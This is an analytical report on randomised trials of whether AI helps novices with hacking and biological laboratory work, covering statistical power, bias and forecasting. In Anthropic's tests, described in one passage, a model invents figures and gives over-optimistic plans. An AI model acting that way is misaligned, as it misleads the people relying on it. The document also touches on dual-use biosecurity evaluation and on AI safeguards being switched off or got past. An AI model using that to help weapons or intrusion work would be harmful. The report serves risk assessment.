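The RAND and AISI tests had no defenders, so the main evidence of how agents perform against defenders comes from real intrusions. In November 2026 the FBI warned about Artex, an AI hacking tool released in July for companies to test their own security. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* reports that in some attacks Artex broke into a system within three hours of first targeting it. Its activity on a network is conspicuous enough that it can set off alarms, but it often works faster than people can investigate them.

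Suppose a company's staff take six hours to respond to an alarm. An intruder who needs two days to reach valuable data will probably fail, and one who needs three hours will succeed, even if the faster intruder is clumsier. Speed can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed without any improvement in technique. An automatic system that cut off suspicious accounts within minutes would remove most of that advantage.

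Artex mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. Criminals got into Barracuda, the email security company, with a password that the company had failed to cancel after it stopped working with a supplier. In South Korea, intruders stole the personal data of at least 68,000 people from financial institutions, some of which didn't require a second proof of identity. A human intruder could have exploited the same weaknesses, though perhaps not before someone noticed.

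The largest Artex attack is weak evidence about beginners. Intruders broke into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and through it reached the cloud systems of at least 2,250 customers. Microsoft thinks the intruders were probably Chinese, and their choice of a supplier with access to thousands of other companies suggests they were skilled.

Investigators can study only the intruders they find. The firewall intruder, the hacker Fagerland watched and SOCRadar's French speaker were easy to find because they left their systems exposed on the internet. Skilled offenders who use AI are less likely to make that mistake, so beginners are probably overrepresented in the published cases. The cases also omit beginners whose agents got nowhere, since failed attempts are rarely reported. They show that some people with little skill can now break into poorly protected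 organisations, but not what proportion of those who try succeed.

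## Does AI help novices carry out laboratory work?

Biological attacks are too rare for crime statistics to show whether AI has any effect on them, so AI companies and governments have had to rely on experiments. Biology now has some of the longest and most careful uplift trials in any field. Their results matter beyond biology because they show that a high test score can be a poor predictor of success at a practical task.

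The early trials involved no laboratory work. In 2024, RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack on paper. Some used the internet alone and others also used one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly higher than those made without AI, and plans made with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI ran a similar test that year with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences could have been due to chance. The models used in both trials are now long out of date.

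### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial with novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

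Participants worked by themselves for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what they had to produce but not how, and staff taught them only safety and, before the trial began, general chatbot use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, so refusals probably had little effect on the outcome. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

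The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they are easier than a real project because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
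|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Pooled estimate for the core tasks | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The interval for growing cells is a rough calculation from the published percentages. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up exercise and a measurement task.

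### Two fair readings of one trial

People with AI did not complete the core tasks more often, so "no significant difference" is a fair summary. But only nine participants completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The uncertainty interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it, so we can learn very little about how much AI helps from the main measure alone.

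"A modest benefit" is also fair, because most of the other evidence favors the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks. If AI made no difference to growing cells, a lead as large as the trial's would occur about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also grew its cells about six days sooner on average.

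According to the pooled analysis, AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, and there is an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. But it makes a very large effect unlikely, since a tripling of novices' success on tasks like these would fall outside the interval.

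The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got found an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Participants in RAND's hacking trial also got further with AI but did not reliably reach the end.

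Small improvements on each task multiply, as they do along the steps of a break-in, but a trial of this size can still miss the combined effect. If AI raised the chance of completing each of three tasks from 40% to 48%, about five people in a group of 77 would complete all three without AI, and eight or nine would with it. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports no significant advantage from AI on the full set of core tasks, but also "a positive trend".

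The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 27% forecast was clearly too high, because only four successes among the 77 people with AI would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 13%.

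However, the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what beginners can do in a laboratory, rather than what AI adds. Their forecasts of how many novices would succeed, 30% without AI and 40% with it, were the furthest off, but the ratio between them is 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks.

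### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Between the second week and the eighth, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so AI users weren't simply having a harder time. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These ratings fit the view that people learn practical skills badly from written instructions, since a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

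The AI users were probably doing slightly better than the other group even as they grew more disappointed, so their loss of confidence doesn't measure uplift. They saw the models' wrong answers but couldn't see how they would have done without the models. Offenders who complain on forums that AI is useless can't see this either.

The low completion rates seemed to support the idea that beginners fail because they lack practical skill, however good the advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenged this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

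They focused on the DNA task, which began with planning on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces but only 12 of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. By the end of the trial, only 29 people were working from a plan that could have succeeded.

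| AI group in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate for the hands-on part is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than the 12 out of 56, or 21%, implied by the original count. If a better model had given all 60 people a correct plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who arrived at a good plan in 2025 may also have been better at the practical work. Still, correcting the planning errors could raise the number who succeed considerably, even if people's dexterity stayed the same.

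Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their recount of the DNA task covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether people made more planning errors with the models than they would have without them. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used a looser standard, which Rodriguez and colleagues rejected.

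### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains among novices who worked entirely on a computer. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that could take hours. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

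The claim that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Odds ratios make gains look larger than ratios of success rates do, particularly when success is common. An improvement from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 4, which is an odds ratio of 4, but people are only 1.6 times as accurate. The distortion is small in this case, because accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI as without it.

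On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts without AI scored 31.0%. On a test of problem-solving in virology, novices with AI also outscored the experts, 27.7% to 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues describe as ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Much of the evidence also comes from just ten participants without a scientific background, who answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and working without it.

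AI gave no advantage on one long virology exercise, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key published paper. If so, AI's usefulness on other tasks may have come partly from finding information that a well-prepared person would already have. But the exercise is an imperfect test of this idea, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

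Models working alone often did better than the people who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Comparing novices with the best model exaggerates the gap a little, because participants couldn't know in advance which model to trust.

Part of the explanation is that novices overruled models that were more accurate than they were. About 83% of novices tried to check the models' answers, and those who relied more on the models tended to score higher. If a model is right half the time and a novice is right one time in 20, most changes the novice makes to the model's answers will be for the worse.

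People using AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. People and AI may achieve more together than AI does alone. But a few participants had found the exam's questions published in full online, so the higher score may also reflect how easy the questions were to look up.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Users may have had difficulties they didn't mention, and there is less reason for a chatbot to refuse a multiple-choice question than a request for help with an attack.

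### Plans written with AI

Governments and companies have continued to test how well people plan with AI. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, UK AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. AISI published this in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols for chemistry and biology.

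AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is evidence of uplift only if people without AI do worse. In Active Site's trial, more than half the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find difficult.

Anthropic has run similar trials with experts. In a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

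Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, describes a wider range of exercises. Experts tried to develop attack scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

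In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a skilled AI user to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. These results suggest that AI helps biologists work outside their own field. They don't show whether it helps novices, because every team included a biologist with a PhD.

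Anthropic's science fellows, who were not weapons experts, also tried to design a new biological threat with the model's help. The model contributed much of the design, but reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible because the practical steps had serious gaps. The fellows found that they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions.

None of these exercises with Mythos 5.1 had a comparison group working without AI, so they can't measure uplift in the way Active Site's trial did. An expert who rates a model's help has to estimate how well people would do without it, and the three chemists' ratings spanned almost the whole scale. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but as a precaution it treats the model as having this ability and applies its stricter safeguards.

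### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether AI makes a large difference or almost none, but they tested different kinds of work.

| Study | What people had to do | Result with AI divided by result without |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, as reported by Transformer | Write a workable protocol | Almost 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | 3.4 |
| Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview | Write a plan (experts only) | 1.7 |
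| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three laboratory tasks | 0.79 |

The age of the models can't explain the gap between Zhang's result and Hong's, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, as METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in an article by one of the laboratory trial's co-authors. Yet only 5.2% of the novices who could use these models in a laboratory completed the core tasks.

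The ratios exaggerate the contrast, though. Over half the people without AI could already grow cells, so no tool could have multiplied their success rate by more than 1.8. AI's apparent benefit was about 14 percentage points for growing cells and 12 for the computer tasks. AI was much less useful for the full set of tasks, where a person had to get a long series of things right.

Test questions also leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it in technical language and find the relevant facts alone, whereas in a test question someone has already done all three. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, acknowledges that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

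Recent models still have some of the same difficulty when they work alone. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents, built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. When given a one-sentence hint, the models showed that they had the knowledge they needed, so they seem to have had trouble recognising what mattered. The scores may be somewhat harsh, because the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, and another choice could have been reasonable.

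Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that trained scientists use AI heavily but, like novices, get less help from it in the laboratory. Inexperience is therefore not the only reason that Active Site's novices gained so little.

Making a trial longer can shrink or increase the measured effect of AI. If everyone would eventually succeed, a long enough trial would produce a risk ratio of 1 however much time AI had saved. Something like this may have happened with the cells, which the AI group grew sooner, and in the much smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, where most of the early advantage from AI disappeared after a second attempt. For the harder tasks, eight weeks may have been too short for a lead on the early steps to result in more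 people finishing.

Newer models could change the result more than extra time would. Mythos 5.1 alone scored 58% on the virology test where experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28% in Zhang's study. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues still expected only modest progress in a repeat of Active Site's trial after learning the 2025 results. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts look low if planning errors mattered as much in 2025 as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest. But participants would still have to complete the other two core tasks, and a novice with a perfect plan can still ruin a sample by handling it badly.

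Skill in using AI probably matters too, but there is less evidence for this than one might expect. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what was going wrong. Yet people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. Heavy users may have been the people having the most trouble, which would hide a real benefit. Consulting a model more may also be no help if its advice is wrong.

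The computer study shows the opposite danger, because participants often lost marks by departing from good advice. A novice needs to know when to trust the model and when to challenge it, which takes much of the knowledge that the novice lacks. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model gave over-optimistic plans, invented figures and made estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten. It readily revised its plans when users objected. Users who knew enough to object caught more of the errors, while the others carried them into the next step.

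## What do uplift trials fail to capture?

A randomised trial measures how much AI helped particular people with particular tasks. Applying the result to offenders assumes that it holds for other people in other circumstances, and the differences can make uplift look larger or smaller than it is. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The interviewees described problems ranging from volunteers who were very different from criminals to chatbots that changed in the middle of a study.

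### Too few people to notice a doubling

The simplest way to miss uplift is to test too few people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest of its kind, but it had only about 76 people in each group. Of those without AI, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, and AI would have had to raise that rate substantially before the researchers were likely to notice.

Researchers usually want a test to have two properties. If AI makes no difference, the test should wrongly report a gain no more than 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test). If AI does help, the test should detect the gain at least 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. Suppose AI really raises the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, a gap of 13.4 percentage points. Four steps give the chance of detecting it:

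1. If AI made no difference and both groups succeeded at the average of the two rates, 13.3%, the gap between them would still vary by chance. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, would be √(2 × 0.133 × 0.867 / 76), or 5.5 points.
2. To pass a one-sided 5% test, the measured gap must be at least 1.645 times as large as that, or 9.1 points.
3. If the true rates are 6.6% and 20%, the measured gap varies around 13.4 points, with a standard deviation of √((0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 76), or 5.4 points.
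4. The 9.1-point cutoff is 4.3 points below 13.4, which is 0.8 standard deviations. The measured gap will be above the cutoff about 79% of the time.

A trial of this size therefore has roughly 80% power only if AI triples the success rate. The same calculation gives these results for other effects:

| True success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 | 18% |
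| 13.2% | 2 | 39% |
| 20% | 3 | 79% |
| 26.4% | 4 | 96% |

If AI doubled novices' success rate, researchers would miss the effect about 60% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need about 250 people in each group.

The formula agrees with what Hong and colleagues report. They expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. For those rates and 90% power, the formula gives 75 people per group, the number they planned for. After the trial, they calculated that it had 36% power to detect a rise to about 12.4% and 73% power to detect a rise to about 17.5%, which fits the table. They used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the formula and better suited to small numbers. With that test, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 22%.

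Most studies are smaller still. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median total of 110 participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on biological, chemical and similar threats, including laboratory studies with eight and ten people and a planning exercise with 15 teams.

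"Not significant" is a poor summary of trials like these. The laboratory trial's interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which leaves a doubling open but makes a quadrupling unlikely. A huge trial with an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would also be "not significant", even though it would rule out a doubling. A government that worries about misuse mostly wants to know how large the effect could be, which it can read from the upper end of the interval. But the interval allows only for chance, not for the other errors described below.

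### Errors that make uplift look larger

Low power usually hides uplift, but it also exaggerates the effects researchers detect. If five out of 76 people succeed without AI, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only when at least 13 out of 76 succeed with it, which is 2.6 times as many. So if AI really doubles the success rate, a trial like this can reach significance only by overstating the gain. Someone who reads only about significant results will therefore overestimate uplift.

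People can badly misjudge how much AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Economics experts had forecast a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

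We can infer little about offenders from the slowdown itself. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had to meet high standards, whereas someone writing malware for a single attack can put up with messy code. The programmers also used tools from early 2025. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how much they thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is more relevant. It is a reason to be cautious about forum members' stories of the hours ChatGPT saved them, and about the participants who told Anthropic that they couldn't have done a task without its model.

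People can also err in the other direction, as the laboratory trial's disappointed AI users probably did.

By 2026, people were reporting much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. The median respondent also believed AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The tools had improved, so some of this gain is probably real. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

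A trial's setting can also exaggerate uplift. Participants don't have to find a victim, collect a payment or avoid arrest, any of which may be the bottleneck in a real crime. They also have no reason to hide what they're doing. An offender who fears that a chatbot company will report a suspicious request may ask vaguer questions or settle for a weaker model.

The control group may also have less help than a real offender. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. These restrictions suit a study of people working alone, but AI adds less for offenders who can ask a forum for advice or pay someone to do the difficult part.

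The same requirement to work separately could cause the opposite error for organised groups, by understating what AI would add to a team. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that groups can turn information into practical ability by pooling their skills and equipment, but the trial's participants weren't able to do this.

Trials sometimes give the AI group other help along with the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that if researchers also teach that group how to plan its work, they can't tell whether the AI or the teaching helped. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same four hours of chatbot training before dividing them into groups.

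### Errors that make uplift look smaller

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and ran into a problem that could also affect trials of hacking or laboratory work. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

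The experiment covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and says they probably understate the time saved.

One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and five others that take two hours with or without AI. All six would take 30 hours without AI and 12 with it, a saving of 60%. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

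*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing people and tasks mattered. The overall speedup was about 6%, and it rose to about 20% under assumptions about the missing data that deliberately favoured AI. The 20% is not meant as a best guess, but it suggests that the missing data could matter more than anything the experiment measured.

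A trial on crime could lose its most capable AI users in the same way. People who do all their programming with an agent may not volunteer for a hacking study that gives them a 50% chance of working without one.

Some people in the control group may use AI anyway. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits fully. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for study help, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. More may have used it, since people had a reason not to admit it.

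Even control groups that obey the ban on using AI are becoming less like people from a world without it. Someone who has used chatbots for three years may have learned from them how to write a script or find a scientific protocol, and will keep that knowledge when the researchers block access. Comparing such people with participants who can use AI leaves out part of the uplift that AI has already provided.

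Participants may also fail to get the best out of a model, which researchers call weak elicitation. In the laboratory trial, each participant used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million over eight weeks, while the UK's AI Security Institute allowed agents 50 million tokens for a single attempt at a hacking task. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies gave people only one model. An offender who gets a bad answer from one chatbot can try another.

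One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with today's models now with how well they will do with them in a few years. A trial may measure the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second, which a trial with inexperienced users will probably underestimate.

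A trial's average result can hide large gains by a few people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that participants who were good at using AI could often make up for gaps in their knowledge of hacking, while some experts who struggled to get useful answers did worse than their knowledge would suggest. Suppose 100 people try to break into a network. AI enables five to succeed who would otherwise have failed, and distracts five others so that they fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. The average effect is zero, but outside the trial the five who were distracted can stop using AI, while the other five keep their new ability.

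A trial may include none of the rare people whom AI would make dangerous. If 1% of novices could complete the laboratory tasks only with AI's help, there was a 46% chance that the 77 people given AI included none of them (0.99⁷⁷ = 0.46). If the group did include one, the researchers would have counted one extra success, which they couldn't have told apart from luck.

Researchers also recruit people to attempt the task, tell them what to achieve and often pay them to keep going, so they can't observe whether AI would lead someone to try a crime they would otherwise have thought too hard, or to persist after early failures. Suppose 1,000 people are curious about hacking. Without AI, 50 of them persist for a month, and with AI 200 do. If 10% of those who persist eventually break into something, AI has raised the number of intruders from 5 to 20. Researchers who paid both groups to stay for a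 month would measure the same 10% success rate in each and conclude that AI provided no uplift.

A trial can test only a few of the ways to commit a crime. Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who warned that finding no uplift for one method doesn't rule out uplift for methods nobody studied. This limit matters more for crime than for most jobs, because an offender can choose whichever method AI helps with most.

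Finally, models improve faster than researchers can publish. RAND published its hacking trial more than nine months after the release of GPT-5, one of the models participants used. If AI improved at the rate the AI Security Institute estimated, the hacking tasks it could complete became roughly four times as long in that time.

Models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, so the AI group did most of its work with older models. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed one model starting to refuse far more requests, although its name hadn't changed. If this happens during a trial, participants who start late may be testing a less helpful tool than those who started early.

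### Errors that can go either way

Testing students can overstate or understate the uplift that offenders get from AI. In the laboratory trial 81% of participants were undergraduates, who are probably better than most people at learning from written advice and more used to chatbots, so uplift would look larger than it is for an ordinary offender. But a determined offender might work on a problem for a year and can spend money on better tools, which would make the trial's estimate too low. For governments and well-funded groups, the size of the effect also depends on the measure used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they gain less from AI in relative terms, because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. If AI raised a state team's chance of success from 80% to 88% and a novice's from 2% to 4%, the novice would have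 the larger risk ratio (2 against 1.1), but the state team would gain more percentage points (8 against 2).

When a trial measures speed, a time limit can hide part of the speedup from AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers by running the original code, with or without an AI agent. Those with the agent were about twice as fast. But a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished, so the true speedup was probably larger. Suppose that, without AI, four people take two hours each and a fifth person would need ten. If the session ends at three hours, the recorded average is 2.2 hours instead of 3.6. If people with AI average 1.1 hours, the trial records a twofold speedup instead of the true 3.3-fold one.

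The same time limit would exaggerate AI's effect on success rates. Everyone with an agent finished in time, compared with about 80% of those without one, but the remaining participants might have succeeded with more time.

Results can also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. They were on in RAND's hacking trial and off in the laboratory trial, so the laboratory trial may overstate what people could do with the public versions of the models. Each choice suits a different question, and readers will go wrong if they use one trial's result to answer the other's question.

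Because participants always know whether they have AI, their expectations can affect the result. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, people in the control group may be disappointed and stop trying, which makes AI look more useful, or they may work harder to prove that they don't need it. The two groups in the laboratory trial had similar levels of effort and frustration, which suggests that neither reaction was strong there.

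A further problem arises when AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes between the tasks that people did before they had AI and the ones they choose once they have it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of their work lies between the gains on the two sets of tasks:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a fraudster can make $20 an hour from phone calls or $10 an hour from fake online shops, and so makes calls. AI triples the income from fake shops to $30 an hour but doesn't help with calls. Researchers who test phone fraud will find no uplift, and those who test fake shops will find a threefold uplift. The fraudster switches to fake shops and earns 1.5 times as much as before. Neither trial gives that figure, even if the researchers measured their task perfectly.

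The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose accordingly. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt this, since its programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Offenders could make the same mistake and move to a kind of crime where AI helps them less than they believe.

### How strict should a trial be?

Researchers have proposed very different ways to deal with these problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for running stricter trials. One concerns the p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI made no difference. For a new claim about AI's effects, it should be below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because the field is young, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and an early false alarm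 could set a bad precedent.

The guidelines also discourage dividing results into significant and non-significant. Researchers should instead state the effect size and its confidence interval, and describe the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong.

They should also replace the term "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison. Each finding should follow a template that includes the same details. For the laboratory trial, it would read roughly like this: "Among 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, access to the leading chatbots of mid-2025 multiplied the rate of completing three laboratory tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." Evidence about anyone else would require another study. This wording would be hard to mistake for a statement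 about terrorists or about the models of 2026.

Under the stricter threshold, a two-sided test at 0.005, a trial would need about 540 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, compared with 250 in the earlier calculation. For a given trial size, a stricter threshold also means that researchers miss more real gains. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence from a company that says its product makes workers more productive, but when the concern is misuse, missing a real gain may be worse than a false alarm.

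The guidelines partly address this by requiring intervals and suggesting equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that any effect is smaller than a stated size before they conclude that AI makes no important difference. The laboratory trial could not have passed such a test with a doubling as the stated size.

Romero-Severson and colleagues reached almost the opposite view after their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommend dividing the work into segments, letting people attempt each segment even if they failed the previous one, and recording their mistakes. They also recommend giving observations of how people use AI as much weight as the success rate.

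The pilot gives some support to this view. In an early version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused people and led the researchers to suggest that, as a safeguard, a model could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. The researchers would not have got this idea from a success rate alone. Similarly, participants' notebooks and chats from the larger laboratory trial later showed how many had failed because of bad planning rather than poor manual skill.

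Detailed notes might explain each person's outcome, but they can't establish whether AI caused a difference between groups, because they can't show what the same person would have done in the other group. After the first attempt in the pilot, ChatGPT users led by three successes to one. If ChatGPT made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants, sometimes by suggesting another prompt, which could have hidden a real difference. By the end, seven people had completed all the steps, but tests confirmed proinsulin for only five of them, three with ChatGPT and two without.

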